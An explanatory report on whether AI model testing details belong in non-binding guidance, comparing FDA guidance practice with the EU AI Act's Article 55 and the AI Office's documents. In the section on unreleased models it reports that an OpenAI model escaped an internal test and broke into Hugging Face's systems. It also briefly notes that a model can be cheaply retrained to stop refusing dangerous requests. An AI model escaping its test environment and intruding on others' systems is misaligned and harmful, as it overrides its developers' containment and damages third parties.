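# Putting AI test details in non-binding guidance documents

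## What guidance documents are, and what an AI testing law leaves open

A guidance document is a public authority's published statement of how it interprets the law or intends to use its powers. It does not itself create legal duties. Legislatures that want companies to test a product usually put the duty to test in a statute and leave much of the method to others. Guidance is one place to set out that method. This is now a practical question for AI models because the European Union (EU) has a testing duty in force, enforceable by fines.

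The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether medicines and many medical devices may be sold. According to the *Background* page on its guidance practices, the FDA has long used guidance to set out its current thinking on how to test such products. In the EU, the AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), supervises general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and are used to run chatbots. Safety institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), are government bodies that test AI models and publish testing methods but usually have no power to regulate.

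### The layers of rules

The statute is the firmest layer. A legislature passes it, generally only a legislature can change it, and it binds everyone it covers. The EU's AI Act of 2024 is a statute, although its formal name is Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. An EU "regulation" of this kind is legislation that applies directly in every member state, whereas in the United States the word means a rule that an agency makes.

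Amending a statute takes months even when legislators are in a hurry. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026. The EU's data protection authorities gave their opinion on 20 January, and two advisory committees gave theirs in March and May. The Parliament adopted its position on 16 June, the Council of member-state governments followed on 29 June, and the changes took effect on 27 July. The legislators treated bringing the changes into effect as urgent because most of the Act was due to apply from 2 August.

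The executive can also make binding rules, which rank below the statute, using powers the statute gives it. The Commission can make two kinds, delegated acts and implementing acts. A delegated act supplements the AI Act or changes its less essential parts. The Parliament or the Council can block it by objecting within three months, and either can extend that period by another three months. An implementing act sets uniform conditions for applying the statute, after a committee of member-state representatives has given its opinion. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) is a detailed example of an implementing act. It allows the Commission, when evaluating a model itself, to demand access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to have the provider switch off logging that would track the Commission's work. The regulation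 covers only the Commission's own evaluations and its proceedings for fines, not how providers should test their models.

The American counterpart is the legislative rule, an agency regulation that binds like a statute. An agency must normally put such a rule through notice and comment, which means publishing the proposed rule, inviting public comment, and considering the comments before settling the final text. In *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind*, Nicholas Parrillo calls the procedures for full regulations onerous and observes that agencies can issue guidance far more easily. He writes that the usual justification for the difference is that guidance does not bind as regulations do.

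A technical standard is a written method or specification that a committee of experts has agreed on, for instance how to measure the strength of a cable. Standardisation bodies write and revise standards through these committees. A standard is not binding by itself, but a statute can attach a benefit to following it. The AI Act does this for harmonised standards, which European standardisation bodies adopt at the Commission's request. A provider that complies with one gains a presumption of conformity, meaning that the authorities start by assuming it meets the duties the standard covers. Standards have been slow to arrive, and in the Digital Omnibus the legislators gave this delay as one reason for postponing the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

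*Article 56* of the European Union's AI Act directs the AI Office to encourage and facilitate the drafting of codes of practice. The Office may invite model providers and national authorities to take part, and academics, civil society groups and independent experts may support the work. The Office also encourages later revision, particularly as standards emerge. This process produced the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose safety and security chapter lists the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio among its working-group chairs. Providers choose whether to sign. Those who do can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, but it brings no presumption of conformity, and in 2026 the legislators described its legal effect as limited.

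Guidance is the least binding layer. The authority that enforces the law writes it and can change it without going back to the legislature. The FDA's *Good guidance practices* (2019), the regulation that governs the agency's use of guidance, defines it as documents that describe "the agency's interpretation of or policy on a regulatory issue", including documents on how to test products. The definition excludes speeches, press material, warning letters and other communications addressed to a single firm. FDA guidance binds neither the public nor the agency, and a firm may use a method other than the one in the guidance if it complies with the statute and the regulations. The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models are also not legally binding, according to its *General FAQ*, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

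Lawyers use the term soft law for written norms that are meant to steer conduct but are not legally binding. These include guidance, voluntary codes, recommendations and the safety institutes' testing documents. Most early AI governance was soft law. *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, by the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha, contrasts the EU's binding rules with the ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations that regulators around the world mostly issued. The contrast holds for the duties in the AI Act but much less well for the details of those duties, as the provision on model testing shows.

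### One duty and its gaps

That provision is point (a) in the first paragraph of the European Union's *Article 55*, or Article 55(1)(a). It obliges certain providers to "perform model evaluation in accordance with standardised protocols and tools" that reflect the state of the art. The evaluation is meant to identify and mitigate systemic risks, and it must include "conducting and documenting adversarial testing", in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm. Systemic risks are those that come with the most capable models and could do serious damage across the EU, for example to public health or public security.

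The duty applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers that don't comply. Three weeks later, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with additional questions about Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models, as the lawyer Andreas Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026).

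A provider trying to answer such questions gets little help from the sentence, which names no tests. To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a provider might give it a written virology exam, have it correct faulty laboratory protocols, or compare how far novices get in a laboratory with and without its help. The exam is cheap and the comparison of novices is expensive, and the three tests can lead to different conclusions about the same model.

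The sentence also doesn't specify how hard testers must try. A low score can mean that a model lacks an ability, or that the testers failed to draw it out. Drawing out a model's abilities is called elicitation. Testers can let the model compute for longer before it answers, give it tools such as a web browser, wrap it in software that lets it work through many steps (scaffolding), or train it further on the task. The Code of Practice goes further than the Act here. *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of AI developers by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, summarizes the Code's requirements. Signatories must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that match the abilities of the people who might misuse the model. This narrows the choice of methods, but someone still has to judge which ones are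 state of the art and how capable the likely misusers are.

A test's result also depends on how many times testers run it and how they count successes, because a model can answer the same question differently on different tries. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 20% of independent attempts. Testers who score each attempt separately will report about 20%, but if they allow five attempts and count the task as solved when any of them succeeds, they will report 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. The second method is called pass@5, and the Future of Life Institute found developers' results in that form for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A small number of runs also leaves the model's true success rate uncertain. If a model fails all 20 runs, that rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 runs without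 a success, and Article 55 allows either number of runs.

The Act also sets no threshold for which evaluation results should cause concern, although it uses a threshold of 10^25 operations to decide which models the duty covers. If a provider finds that its model gives novices some help with a dangerous task, Article 55 requires it to assess and mitigate the risk. The article does not specify how much help is too much, or whether to compare the model with a search engine, a textbook or last year's models.

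The sentence requires providers to document their adversarial testing but doesn't specify what they must record. A provider could record only a score, or it could also include the elicitation methods, the number of attempts, the margin of error, and the tests it tried and dropped. An outside expert would need most of these details to judge whether the score is meaningful.

The term "test details" refers to these gaps: the choice of test, the effort put into elicitation, the sample size, the threshold and the way of reporting results. These parts of a testing duty go out of date fastest, since each depends on what current models can do and on what testers have learned about measuring it. At present, developers decide many of them. Maria Federica Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that decisions about what counts as a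 conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing shape a model's safety profile, yet providers do not have to disclose them as decisions. This is an opinion piece, but the wording of Article 55(1)(a) partly supports her, since it contains no stopping rule and no express duty to explain one.

The drafters left some room for change. Because Article 55 requires tools that reflect the state of the art, a test that satisfied the duty in 2025 can later fall short without any amendment. The Digital Omnibus left the article unchanged. But the phrase "state of the art" does not identify which methods meet it on a given day. It also conflicts somewhat with the word "standardised", since a protocol normally becomes standard only after many people have used it for some time, and by then the best testers may be using newer methods. Someone has to decide which methods currently qualify.

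Several of the layers could do that. Article 55 lets providers rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard is published, and a provider that follows neither must show the Commission that its own means of compliance are adequate. Under Article 56, if the AI Office finds a code inadequate, the Commission may set binding common rules in an implementing act.

Another possibility is to leave the duty in Article 55(1)(a) unchanged and put the open items in guidance. The AI Office would publish a document on which tests it regards as state of the art, how much elicitation it expects, how many runs make a result credible, which results call for action and what a report should contain. It would revise the document as methods change. The claimed advantage is speed, because the authority could replace an outdated test without a new statute or binding rule. The claimed drawbacks are weak legal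 force and uncertainty for firms. A provider could decline to follow the document without that alone breaking any law, and firms would have to work out how far they may depart from a text that is formally optional but comes from the authority that can fine them.

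## How the FDA writes, uses and changes its guidance

The FDA has put test details in non-binding guidance documents for decades. It drafts, labels, applies and revises its guidance under 21 CFR 10.115, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of US agencies' rules. This regulation is a legislative rule, so the agency has to obey it.

The FDA had already written its own "good guidance practices" when Congress passed the Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act of 1997. Congress added parts of those practices to the main statute that the FDA enforces and ordered the agency to issue a regulation consistent with them. The FDA proposed one in February 2000 and received 18 comments, largely from trade organisations. It published the final rule that September in *Administrative Practices and Procedures; Good Guidance Practices* (2000), with a reply to each comment.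 The replies show what firms wanted from guidance and how much of it the agency refused.

### From draft to final version

The regulation divides guidance into two levels. Level 1 documents interpret a legal requirement for the first time, make more than minor changes to a policy, or deal with complex scientific or highly controversial issues. All other guidance is Level 2, which covers existing practices and minor changes. A first document on how to test AI models for dangerous abilities would almost certainly be Level 1, because the science is complex.

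For a Level 1 document, the FDA may take suggestions or hold public meetings before it starts writing. It then posts a draft online, announces it in the Federal Register (the US government's daily journal) and invites comments. It may also present the draft to an advisory committee, a panel of outside experts. After reviewing the comments, the agency writes the final version, announces it, posts it and begins to use it. The FDA can also issue a second draft and ask for comments again, for instance when the subject is very controversial.

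The procedure resembles notice and comment but requires less of the agency. In 2000, many commenters wanted the FDA to reply in writing to comments on its guidance, or at least to explain why a document had changed between the draft and final versions. The FDA would not commit to either, because replying to everyone would delay the documents. It promised only to keep discussing very significant comments, as it often did, when announcing a final version. A firm that objects to a proposed test may therefore never learn why the agency kept it.

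The FDA posts Level 2 documents without first issuing a draft, normally uses them at once, and takes comments afterwards. The level depends on the size of the change, not the importance of the document, so a very minor revision to a highly significant document can be Level 2. This suits test details fairly well, because an authority with the same rule could correct a definition or a formula immediately but would normally need a draft and comments to replace the test itself. The FDA decides the level on its own, and a firm that disagrees can object only after the document is out.

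A Level 1 document can also take effect before anyone has commented on it, if the FDA determines that prior public participation "is not feasible or appropriate". The agency expected to use this exception mainly when public health requires immediate action, when a statute, executive order or court order requires it, or when the new policy is less burdensome for firms and consistent with public health. It must still invite comments on publication and revise the document where appropriate. It also agreed to explain each time why it had not sought comments first. One commenter wanted a 30-day grace period for such documents. The FDA replied that a grace period was unnecessary because guidance isn't binding. That is legally correct, but the request suggests that firms expected to have to adjust anyway.

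Once a document is final, anyone can propose at any time that the FDA revise or withdraw it, and outsiders can also submit their own drafts. The agency must review its guidance periodically and publish a yearly list of topics it may take up, but none of these rules sets a deadline for changing guidance. In 2000, the FDA refused a request to publish new guidance within 30 days of a change in its thinking. It cited limited resources and conceded that good guidance practices often make documents slower to issue. The yearly lists aren't commitments, according to the FDA's *Guidances* page, because priorities can change during the year.

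### Who has to follow a guidance document

The FDA must label its guidance so that readers don't mistake it for law. Each document has to include the word "guidance", the date, the office that issued it, the activity and people it applies to, and a prominent statement that it is not binding. The FDA may not use "shall", "must", "required" or "requirement" in guidance except to describe an existing statutory or regulatory requirement. It uses "should" instead, and a standard paragraph near the front explains that "should" means a recommendation.

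A firm can use an alternative approach without asking permission if the approach meets the statute and the regulations. Some commenters thought the proposed rule required them to discuss alternatives with the FDA, but the agency replied that it was only offering help. FDA investigators are not allowed to list a failure to follow guidance among the faults they record at an inspection. The agency can take enforcement action only when it finds a violation of a statute or a binding regulation.

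Firms that follow the guidance have no guarantee against enforcement action. Two commenters asked for a safe harbour, a promise that the FDA would not take such action against a firm that had followed a guidance document. The FDA refused because guidance does not bind the agency under the statute, and such a promise would bind it. It told firms that "you should not rely on any guidance document, draft or final".

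Guidance binds neither firms nor the FDA as an institution, but it partly binds the staff who review applications. Under the regulation, employees may depart from guidance "only with appropriate justification and supervisory concurrence". A reviewer who thinks a recommended trial is too small therefore needs a reason and a supervisor's agreement to demand a larger one from a firm that followed the document. Much of the guidance's value to firms comes from making reviewers' behaviour more predictable.

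The FDA declined to give written notice of its reasons when staff depart from guidance, although it said it would explain a departure to anyone who asked. The regulation also does not specify whether a reviewer who accepts a firm's alternative approach is departing from the guidance. If supervisors treat it that way, reviewers have to do extra work to accept an alternative, which makes the recommended method easier to approve.

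The FDA also may not bypass the procedure by using a speech, press interview or warning letter to announce new expectations to a broad public for the first time. A firm that thinks an employee has broken these rules, or has treated guidance as binding, can complain to that person's supervisor and then to the next supervisor up. It can also bring in the ombudsman of the centre or office concerned, and if that fails, the agency's chief mediator and ombudsman can become involved. A firm can also petition the FDA formally. The agency itself handles all of these complaints and petitions. One commenter proposed having external auditors examine how staff apply guidance, but the FDA called this unnecessary.

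### Heart risk in diabetes drugs, 2008 to 2020

The FDA's guidance on drugs for type 2 diabetes shows how much a non-binding document can ask for, and how an agency can drop a numerical threshold. The agency accepted these drugs as effective if they lowered HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over recent months. But cardiovascular disease is the leading cause of death among people with diabetes, and by 2008 there were concerns that some diabetes drugs increased the risk of it. An advisory committee discussed the problem in July 2008. In December the agency published *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008) directly as final guidance, for immediate implementation, so that firms would consider cardiovascular risk in drug programmes already under way.

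The FDA recommended that firms show that a new drug would not cause "an unacceptable increase in cardiovascular risk", and it defined "unacceptable" using the risk ratio. This is the rate of serious cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths, among patients taking the drug, divided by the rate in a control group. A ratio of 1.3 means the rate of these events was 30% higher among patients taking the drug. Because a trial can only estimate the true ratio, the FDA looked at the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, the range of ratios reasonably compatible with the data.

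Before applying for approval, a firm was to show that this upper end was below 1.8. If its combined trials could not show this, it was to run a large additional safety trial before applying. If the upper end was between 1.3 and 1.8, and the drug's benefits otherwise justified approval, the firm would generally have to run a further trial after approval to show that it was below 1.3. If it was below 1.3 before approval, a further trial would generally be unnecessary.

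The limits set how much harm the data had to rule out, so the 1.8 limit does not mean that the FDA accepted an 80% increase in heart attacks. A drug that truly raised the risk by 80% would have at most about a 2.5% chance of passing, because the upper end of a two-sided 95% confidence interval falls below the true value only about 2.5% of the time.

Passing depends heavily on the number of events in the trials. With equal groups and N total events, the upper end is roughly the observed ratio multiplied by e^(3.92/√N). If a firm observes a ratio of exactly 1 after 100 events, the upper end is about 1.48, which passes the 1.8 limit but fails the 1.3 limit. With the same ratio after 400 events, the upper end is about 1.22, which passes both. The table gives approximate numbers from this formula. Its last column assumes that two in every hundred patients have an event each year. A patient-year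 is one patient followed for one year.

| Upper limit | Events needed if the observed ratio is exactly 1 | Events needed for a 90% chance of passing if the drug has no effect on risk | Patient-years needed for that 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 45 | 122 | 6,100 |
| 1.3 | 224 | 611 | 30,600 |

Lowering the limit from 1.8 to 1.3 therefore requires about five times as much evidence. On these assumptions, a firm would have to follow about 10,000 patients for three years. The FDA applied the looser limit before approval and the stricter one after, so a promising drug could reach patients while the larger trial continued.

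The FDA also warned against applying the limits mechanically. A firm might observe a ratio of 1.5 in a trial large enough that the interval ran from about 1.25 to just under 1.8. Even the lower end would then indicate harm. The FDA wrote that such a result would not be reassuring, although it met the limit. A threshold in guidance leaves room for this kind of judgement, but gives the firm less certainty.

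The same short document gave the other test details. An independent committee was to decide which events counted, without knowing which patients had received the drug. Firms were to include older patients and those with advanced disease or some kidney impairment, partly because these patients have more events, which makes the estimate more precise. Trials would probably have to last longer than the usual three to six months, and the document gave two years as an example of a minimum. Firms were to write down in advance how they would combine the results of several trials, and to report enough data for the FDA to check the analysis.

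All of this was recommended rather than required, with one exception. In 2007 Congress had given the FDA power to require safety trials after approval, and the FDA cited that power for the trial that would bring the upper end below 1.3. The 1.3 threshold was not binding while it was only in the guidance, but once the FDA used its power to require the trial for a particular drug, that drug's firm had a legal duty to carry it out. An agency can therefore keep a threshold in guidance and make it binding on one firm at a time, if the statute gives it a power it can use to impose the threshold.

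Firms completed many of these trials over the next decade. None showed an increased risk of ischaemic cardiovascular events (those caused by blocked blood flow), and some showed a reduced risk. The FDA later approved drugs such as Jardiance and Victoza for reducing cardiovascular risk as well, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The guidance prompted these trials to check for harm, but they also showed a benefit that HbA1c measurements would not have revealed.

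The results do not quite show that the original worry was mistaken and the trials a waste. Firms may have abandoned drugs with bad early heart results before running a large trial, which would leave only the safer drugs in the completed trials. The finding also concerns ischaemic events, which are caused by clogged arteries, and cardiovascular harm can take other forms, such as heart failure. When the FDA asked an advisory committee in October 2018 whether the recommendations were still appropriate, members stressed that firms should keep collecting data on more than ischaemic events. They also wanted the agency to base its demands for post-approval trials on warning signs in each drug's own data, instead of asking the same of every drug.

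In March 2020 the FDA withdrew the 2008 document, citing the trial results in its notice in the Federal Register (2020). Neither limit had ever been in the statute, so Congress did not have to amend it, and the FDA did not have to repeal a regulation. The legal duty to show that a drug is safe and the power to require trials after approval did not change.

The replacement, the FDA's *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), is a draft with no limit on the risk ratio. It instead recommends at least 4,000 patient-years on the new drug in phase 3 trials (the large trials that precede an application), with at least 1,500 patients taking it for a year or more and 500 for two years or more. It also proposes minimum numbers of vulnerable patients: 500 with moderate to severe kidney disease, 600 with established cardiovascular disease and 600 over 65. A patient can belong to more than one of these groups,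 and at least 1,200 patients should belong to at least one. The draft keeps an adjudication process for cardiovascular events.

This relaxes the requirements, though by less than the missing limits suggest. If the control group were as large as the treated group, and 2% of patients had an event each year, 4,000 patient-years on the drug would yield about 160 events across the two groups. That is more than the 122 in the table for the 1.8 limit and about a quarter of the 611 for the 1.3 limit. The FDA mainly gave up its routine demand for a very large trial.

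The withdrawal took effect immediately, while the replacement was still open for comment and marked "not for implementation". In the notice, the FDA asked for views on basic questions, such as whether the number of patients or the total time on the drug was more important. A firm planning a trial that spring therefore had only provisional recommendations. The change was legally simple, but it came more than eleven years after the FDA set the limits and about seventeen months after the committee met to reconsider them.

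### Testing AI-enabled medical devices

The FDA now applies the same method to medical devices that contain AI, such as software that marks possible tumours on a scan. The statute applies to devices in general, and the FDA uses guidance to explain what evidence it expects for those with AI. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, reports that the agency has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology. Most reached the market through the 510(k) procedure, in which a firm shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale.

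The FDA's central document on testing is *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft published on 7 January 2025. It was still a draft on 2 October 2026, when Taylor reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) that the FDA had made finishing it a top priority for the fiscal year ending in September 2027. Until the FDA finalizes it, its recommendations on testing are more provisional than those in final guidance.

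Much of the draft concerns test data. The FDA wants these data to be independent of the training data, generally to come from different clinical sites, and to be inaccessible to the model's developers. Otherwise a model can score well by picking up accidental features. If the photographs of melanomas in a dataset tend to include a ruler, for instance, a model may learn to recognise the ruler, and test data with the same quirk would not expose the mistake. The agency considers a single site generally insufficient to show that the data represent the intended patients, and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. This is one of the few numbers in its testing recommendations.

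The FDA gives examples of suitable measures to report, including sensitivity, the share of diseased patients whom the device identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy patients whom it clears. Every estimate should come with a confidence interval. Firms should also report results separately by sex, age, race, ethnicity, severity of disease, clinical site and equipment, because a good average can hide poor performance in one group. If a device detects 95% of cancers in 900 patients from one group and 60% in 100 patients from another, its overall sensitivity is 91.5%, even though it misses 40% of cancers in the second group. With only 100 patients in that group, the 95% confidence interval around the 60% would run from about 50% to 70%, so a firm needs enough patients in each group as well as in total.

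A device can also perform differently when a doctor uses it than on its own. The FDA distinguishes tests of the model alone from reader studies, in which doctors interpret images both with and without the device. For software that helps doctors read medical images, reader studies usually provide the main evidence. They have the same basic design as the comparison of novices with and without an AI model's help, and both measure how much the software changes what a person can do.

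The draft lets firms set their own criteria for success or failure. The FDA recommends that they do so before the study and justify the criteria clinically, for example from the literature or earlier investigations. Firms also choose and justify the sample size, the main outcome and the statistical method. The draft sets no minimum sensitivity and has no equivalent of the diabetes guidance's limits of 1.8 and 1.3. The range of products explains much of this difference. The diabetes guidance covered drugs with one purpose and a shared set of possible harms, while the AI draft covers everything from image analysis to software that predicts the course of a disease. A single accuracy threshold would be too strict for some devices and too lax for others. Separate guidance documents cover certain types of device in more detail.

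The draft is therefore firmer on how to conduct and report a test than on what result is good enough. It keeps firms from choosing a convenient threshold after seeing the results, but they still have to find out whether the FDA agrees with the threshold they chose beforehand. They can ask through the Q-Submission Program, the agency's process for giving feedback before an application. An authority that wrote similar guidance for general-purpose AI models would have to cover an even wider range of uses. It would also have to deal with elicitation, which matters less for a device that performs one defined task in a fixed way.

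Firms may also want to change AI software after it is on the market, whereas device regulation assumes a largely finished product. In 2019 the FDA proposed letting firms submit a plan describing future modifications and how they would assess them. Congress authorised these plans by statute in 2022. A firm can make the changes described in its plan without a new application, as long as the device remains safe and effective. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), published as final guidance that August, explains what the plans should contain. For cybersecurity, the FDA similarly relied on its general rules and guidance until Congress set specific requirements for internet-connected devices in 2022, and then issued new guidance on how to meet them. In both areas Congress put the main permission or duty into the statute and left the details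 to guidance, which the FDA could revise.

Devices that use generative AI, the kind of AI behind chatbots, are at an earlier stage. As of June 2026, the Congressional Research Service had found no sign that the FDA had authorised one for sale. In August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking for views on how to evaluate such devices before they reach the market and monitor them afterwards. The regulation allows the agency to seek this kind of input before it has a draft. Taylor reported that by October the agency had put draft guidance on generative AI on its priority list for the coming year.

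## The EU AI Office's guidelines and the documents around them

The European Commission has issued one set of guidelines on general-purpose AI models. A company can use them to work out whether the AI Act applies to it, but they contain very little on how to test a model. For testing details, a provider has to rely on a voluntary code, a few reports and FAQ entries, and its private exchanges with the AI Office.

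Article 96 of the Act obliges the Commission to write guidelines on how to apply the Act in practice. The European Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) on 18 July, fifteen days before the duties they interpret began to apply. They are not binding, and the Court of Justice has final authority over what the Act means, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. A provider therefore breaks no law merely by rejecting one of the Commission's definitions, but it has to persuade the Commission or wait for the Court to rule in its favour.

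### Which models and companies the Act covers

The Act defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality" and its ability to do a wide range of tasks competently. The Commission decided it could not list those tasks, so it chose an indicative criterion that developers can measure. Under this criterion, a model counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy for ability, but it combines model size and the amount of training data in a single number that developers can estimate fairly easily.

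The figure comes from a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, in which the legislators treat models with at least a billion parameters as general. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). A model with a billion parameters therefore reaches 10^23 operations after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

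The criterion has exceptions in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech falls outside the definition even if its training took 10^24 operations, because it does just one thing. A model trained with fewer than 10^23 operations still meets the definition if it is unusually versatile. The second exception could become more important, since developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less compute.

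Many companies adapt models that others have trained, and the Act does not specify when such a company becomes a provider itself. In the Commission's view, a company becomes one when its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. A company that can't find out or estimate the original figure compares its compute with a third of 10^25 operations if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 if it does not.

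A company that modifies a systemic-risk model using more than a third of the original training compute takes on the testing duty in Article 55. The Commission reasons that the original provider could not have foreseen how such a large modification would change the risks. It concedes that few modifications are currently this large. The rule is weaker for small changes that increase risk. A company could use far less compute to train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and could then argue that it is not a provider.

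The Commission can change the 10^23 figure by issuing new guidelines. It had proposed 10^22 in April 2025, then published a figure ten times higher in the final guidelines in July. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), a law firm's summary, points out that fewer models qualify as a result. According to a footnote in the guidelines, the Commission raised the figure because some of the models behind the lower one came from academic groups and research non-profits, and it decided that these were not typical of the models the Act should cover.

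The 10^25 figure, by contrast, is in Article 51 of the Act, and the Commission can adjust it only through a delegated act. A provider whose model will pass 10^25 has to notify the Commission within two weeks and bears the burden of showing that the model does not belong in the systemic-risk class. A provider whose model passes only 10^23 does not have to send this notification.

Guidance nevertheless affects how many models exceed the statutory threshold, because the Act says little about how to count operations and the Commission sets out the method in an annex. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and uses another 2 × 10^24 to generate synthetic training data that it keeps private. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the threshold, so the Act presumes systemic risk. If the synthetic data were publicly accessible, the developer could leave out the operations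 used to generate them, and the model would stay below the threshold. The Commission could therefore change which models Article 55 covers by rewriting the annex, without any change to the Act.

It can do the same through its reading of "high-impact capabilities", the property that the 10^25 threshold is meant to detect. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission takes this level to change over time, so the provider of a model somewhat above 10^25 can argue that its model no longer matches the most advanced ones. The Commission strongly advises providers who make this argument to add details of the model's design and training to their benchmark results. It will not accept safeguards as grounds for an exemption, since in its view a model with safeguards still has the underlying risks.

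It is harder to tell whether the Act covers models that a developer never releases. The question became pressing in the summer of 2026, after an OpenAI model escaped from an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, identifies a gap because the Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Andrš (2026) warns companies in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* against assuming that a model is out of scope because it stays in-house.

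The guidelines partly support Andrš. The Commission regards a model as on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. An unreleased model that a developer depends on to run its public chatbot service might well count as on the market. A model that has only ever run in safety tests fits the exclusion better. If the developer later releases that model, though, the Commission counts everything from the main training run onwards as part of its lifecycle, and the provider has to assess risks throughout.

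### Whether the Commission revised the guidelines in 2026

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) are dated 18 July 2025, and there is no sign of a revised version. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update from July 2026, dates them to 18 July 2026 in one passage and to 28 April 2026 in another, but the content it describes, including the 10^23 criterion, matches the July 2025 text. The April date is very unlikely because the guidelines' download page still listed only the 2025 version at the start of May 2026. The July 2026 date probably has the wrong year, since its day and month match the original.

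The Commission has promised to review the guidelines when experience, technology or court rulings make this necessary, and it may amend or withdraw them. It has set no date for a review.

### What the guidelines contain about testing

The guidelines' provisions on testing mostly concern timing. Providers of systemic-risk models are to assess risks continuously, with more thorough measures at regular intervals and before key decisions in the model's lifecycle. The Commission does not specify which tests to run for dangerous capabilities, how much elicitation to use, how many runs to do or which results should cause concern. The guidelines cover the scope of the duties, and the Commission deliberately left the specific measures for meeting them to the codes of practice.

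External evaluation of models is a young field, and the Commission expects that evaluators' methods may at first be inconsistent. It plans to take this into account in enforcement and, if necessary, to work towards a common approach.

### Where expectations about tests appear

The table lists where a provider can learn what the AI Office expects of its tests. Most of these sources are not guidance documents in the FDA's sense.

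| Source | Who writes it | Public? | Outside input | What happens to a provider that ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice | Independent experts, with the AI Office organising the work | Yes | Broad | It must show compliance by other means |
| Report on "alternative adequate means" | The provider | No | None | It risks more requests for information and, if it cannot show compliance, a fine |
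| Report on reading the Code | The Commission's digital department | Yes | None described | Nothing directly |
| Workshop report on external evaluators | AI Office | Yes | 19 selected organisations | Nothing directly, but the Office may give its evaluators' results less weight |
| Workshop on embedded evaluations | AI Office, using outside proposals | The call for proposals is | Open call, then selected participants | Nothing so far |
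| FAQ | AI Office | Yes | Questions from webinars and consultations | Nothing directly |
| Technical compliance dialogue | AI Office and one provider | No | None | The Office may turn to its formal powers |
| Request for information | AI Office | Only in outline | None | The Commission can fine it |

The Code of Practice is the most detailed of the public documents. Independent experts gave it to the Commission on 10 July 2025, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a reprint of a Commission notice. Most of the relevant providers have signed it, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, an entry in the AI Office's FAQ, although PPC Land reported that Meta would not. Signing benefits providers because the Commission then focuses on whether they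 keep to the Code, and it may reduce a fine based on the commitments they have carried out.

Signatories still decide many details of their tests. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a report from the AI governance research centre GovAI, concludes that providers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate biological risks. Their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ so much that the results are hard to compare. The evaluations also focus more on ordinary public release than on other settings, such as programmes that give trusted users special access. If these findings are right, the Code has left several test details open in one of the areas that worry regulators most.

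A provider that has not signed the Code must show that it complies by "alternative adequate means". In the guidelines, the Commission suggests a gap analysis that compares the provider's measures with those in the Code. It also warns that non-signatories may face more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about what they do. According to GovAI, the Commission draws on the Code when it assesses these alternatives.

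The European Commission's web page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* explains that non-signatories send their reports through EU SEND, a confidential platform. Confidentiality protects trade secrets, but it also keeps other companies from seeing which alternative tests the AI Office has accepted, so each non-signatory has to argue its case without knowing how earlier arguments fared.

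In October 2026 the European Commission's digital department published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to read Commitment 8 of the Code, which concerns who within a company is responsible for systemic risk. The report combines legal analysis with practices from other safety-critical industries and ends with recommendations, including a detailed checklist. It has very little legal force, because it interprets a voluntary code that itself explains how to comply with a statute. It does not cover test methods, but the format would suit them well, because a similar report could explain which elicitation methods currently count as state of the art and be replaced when that changes.

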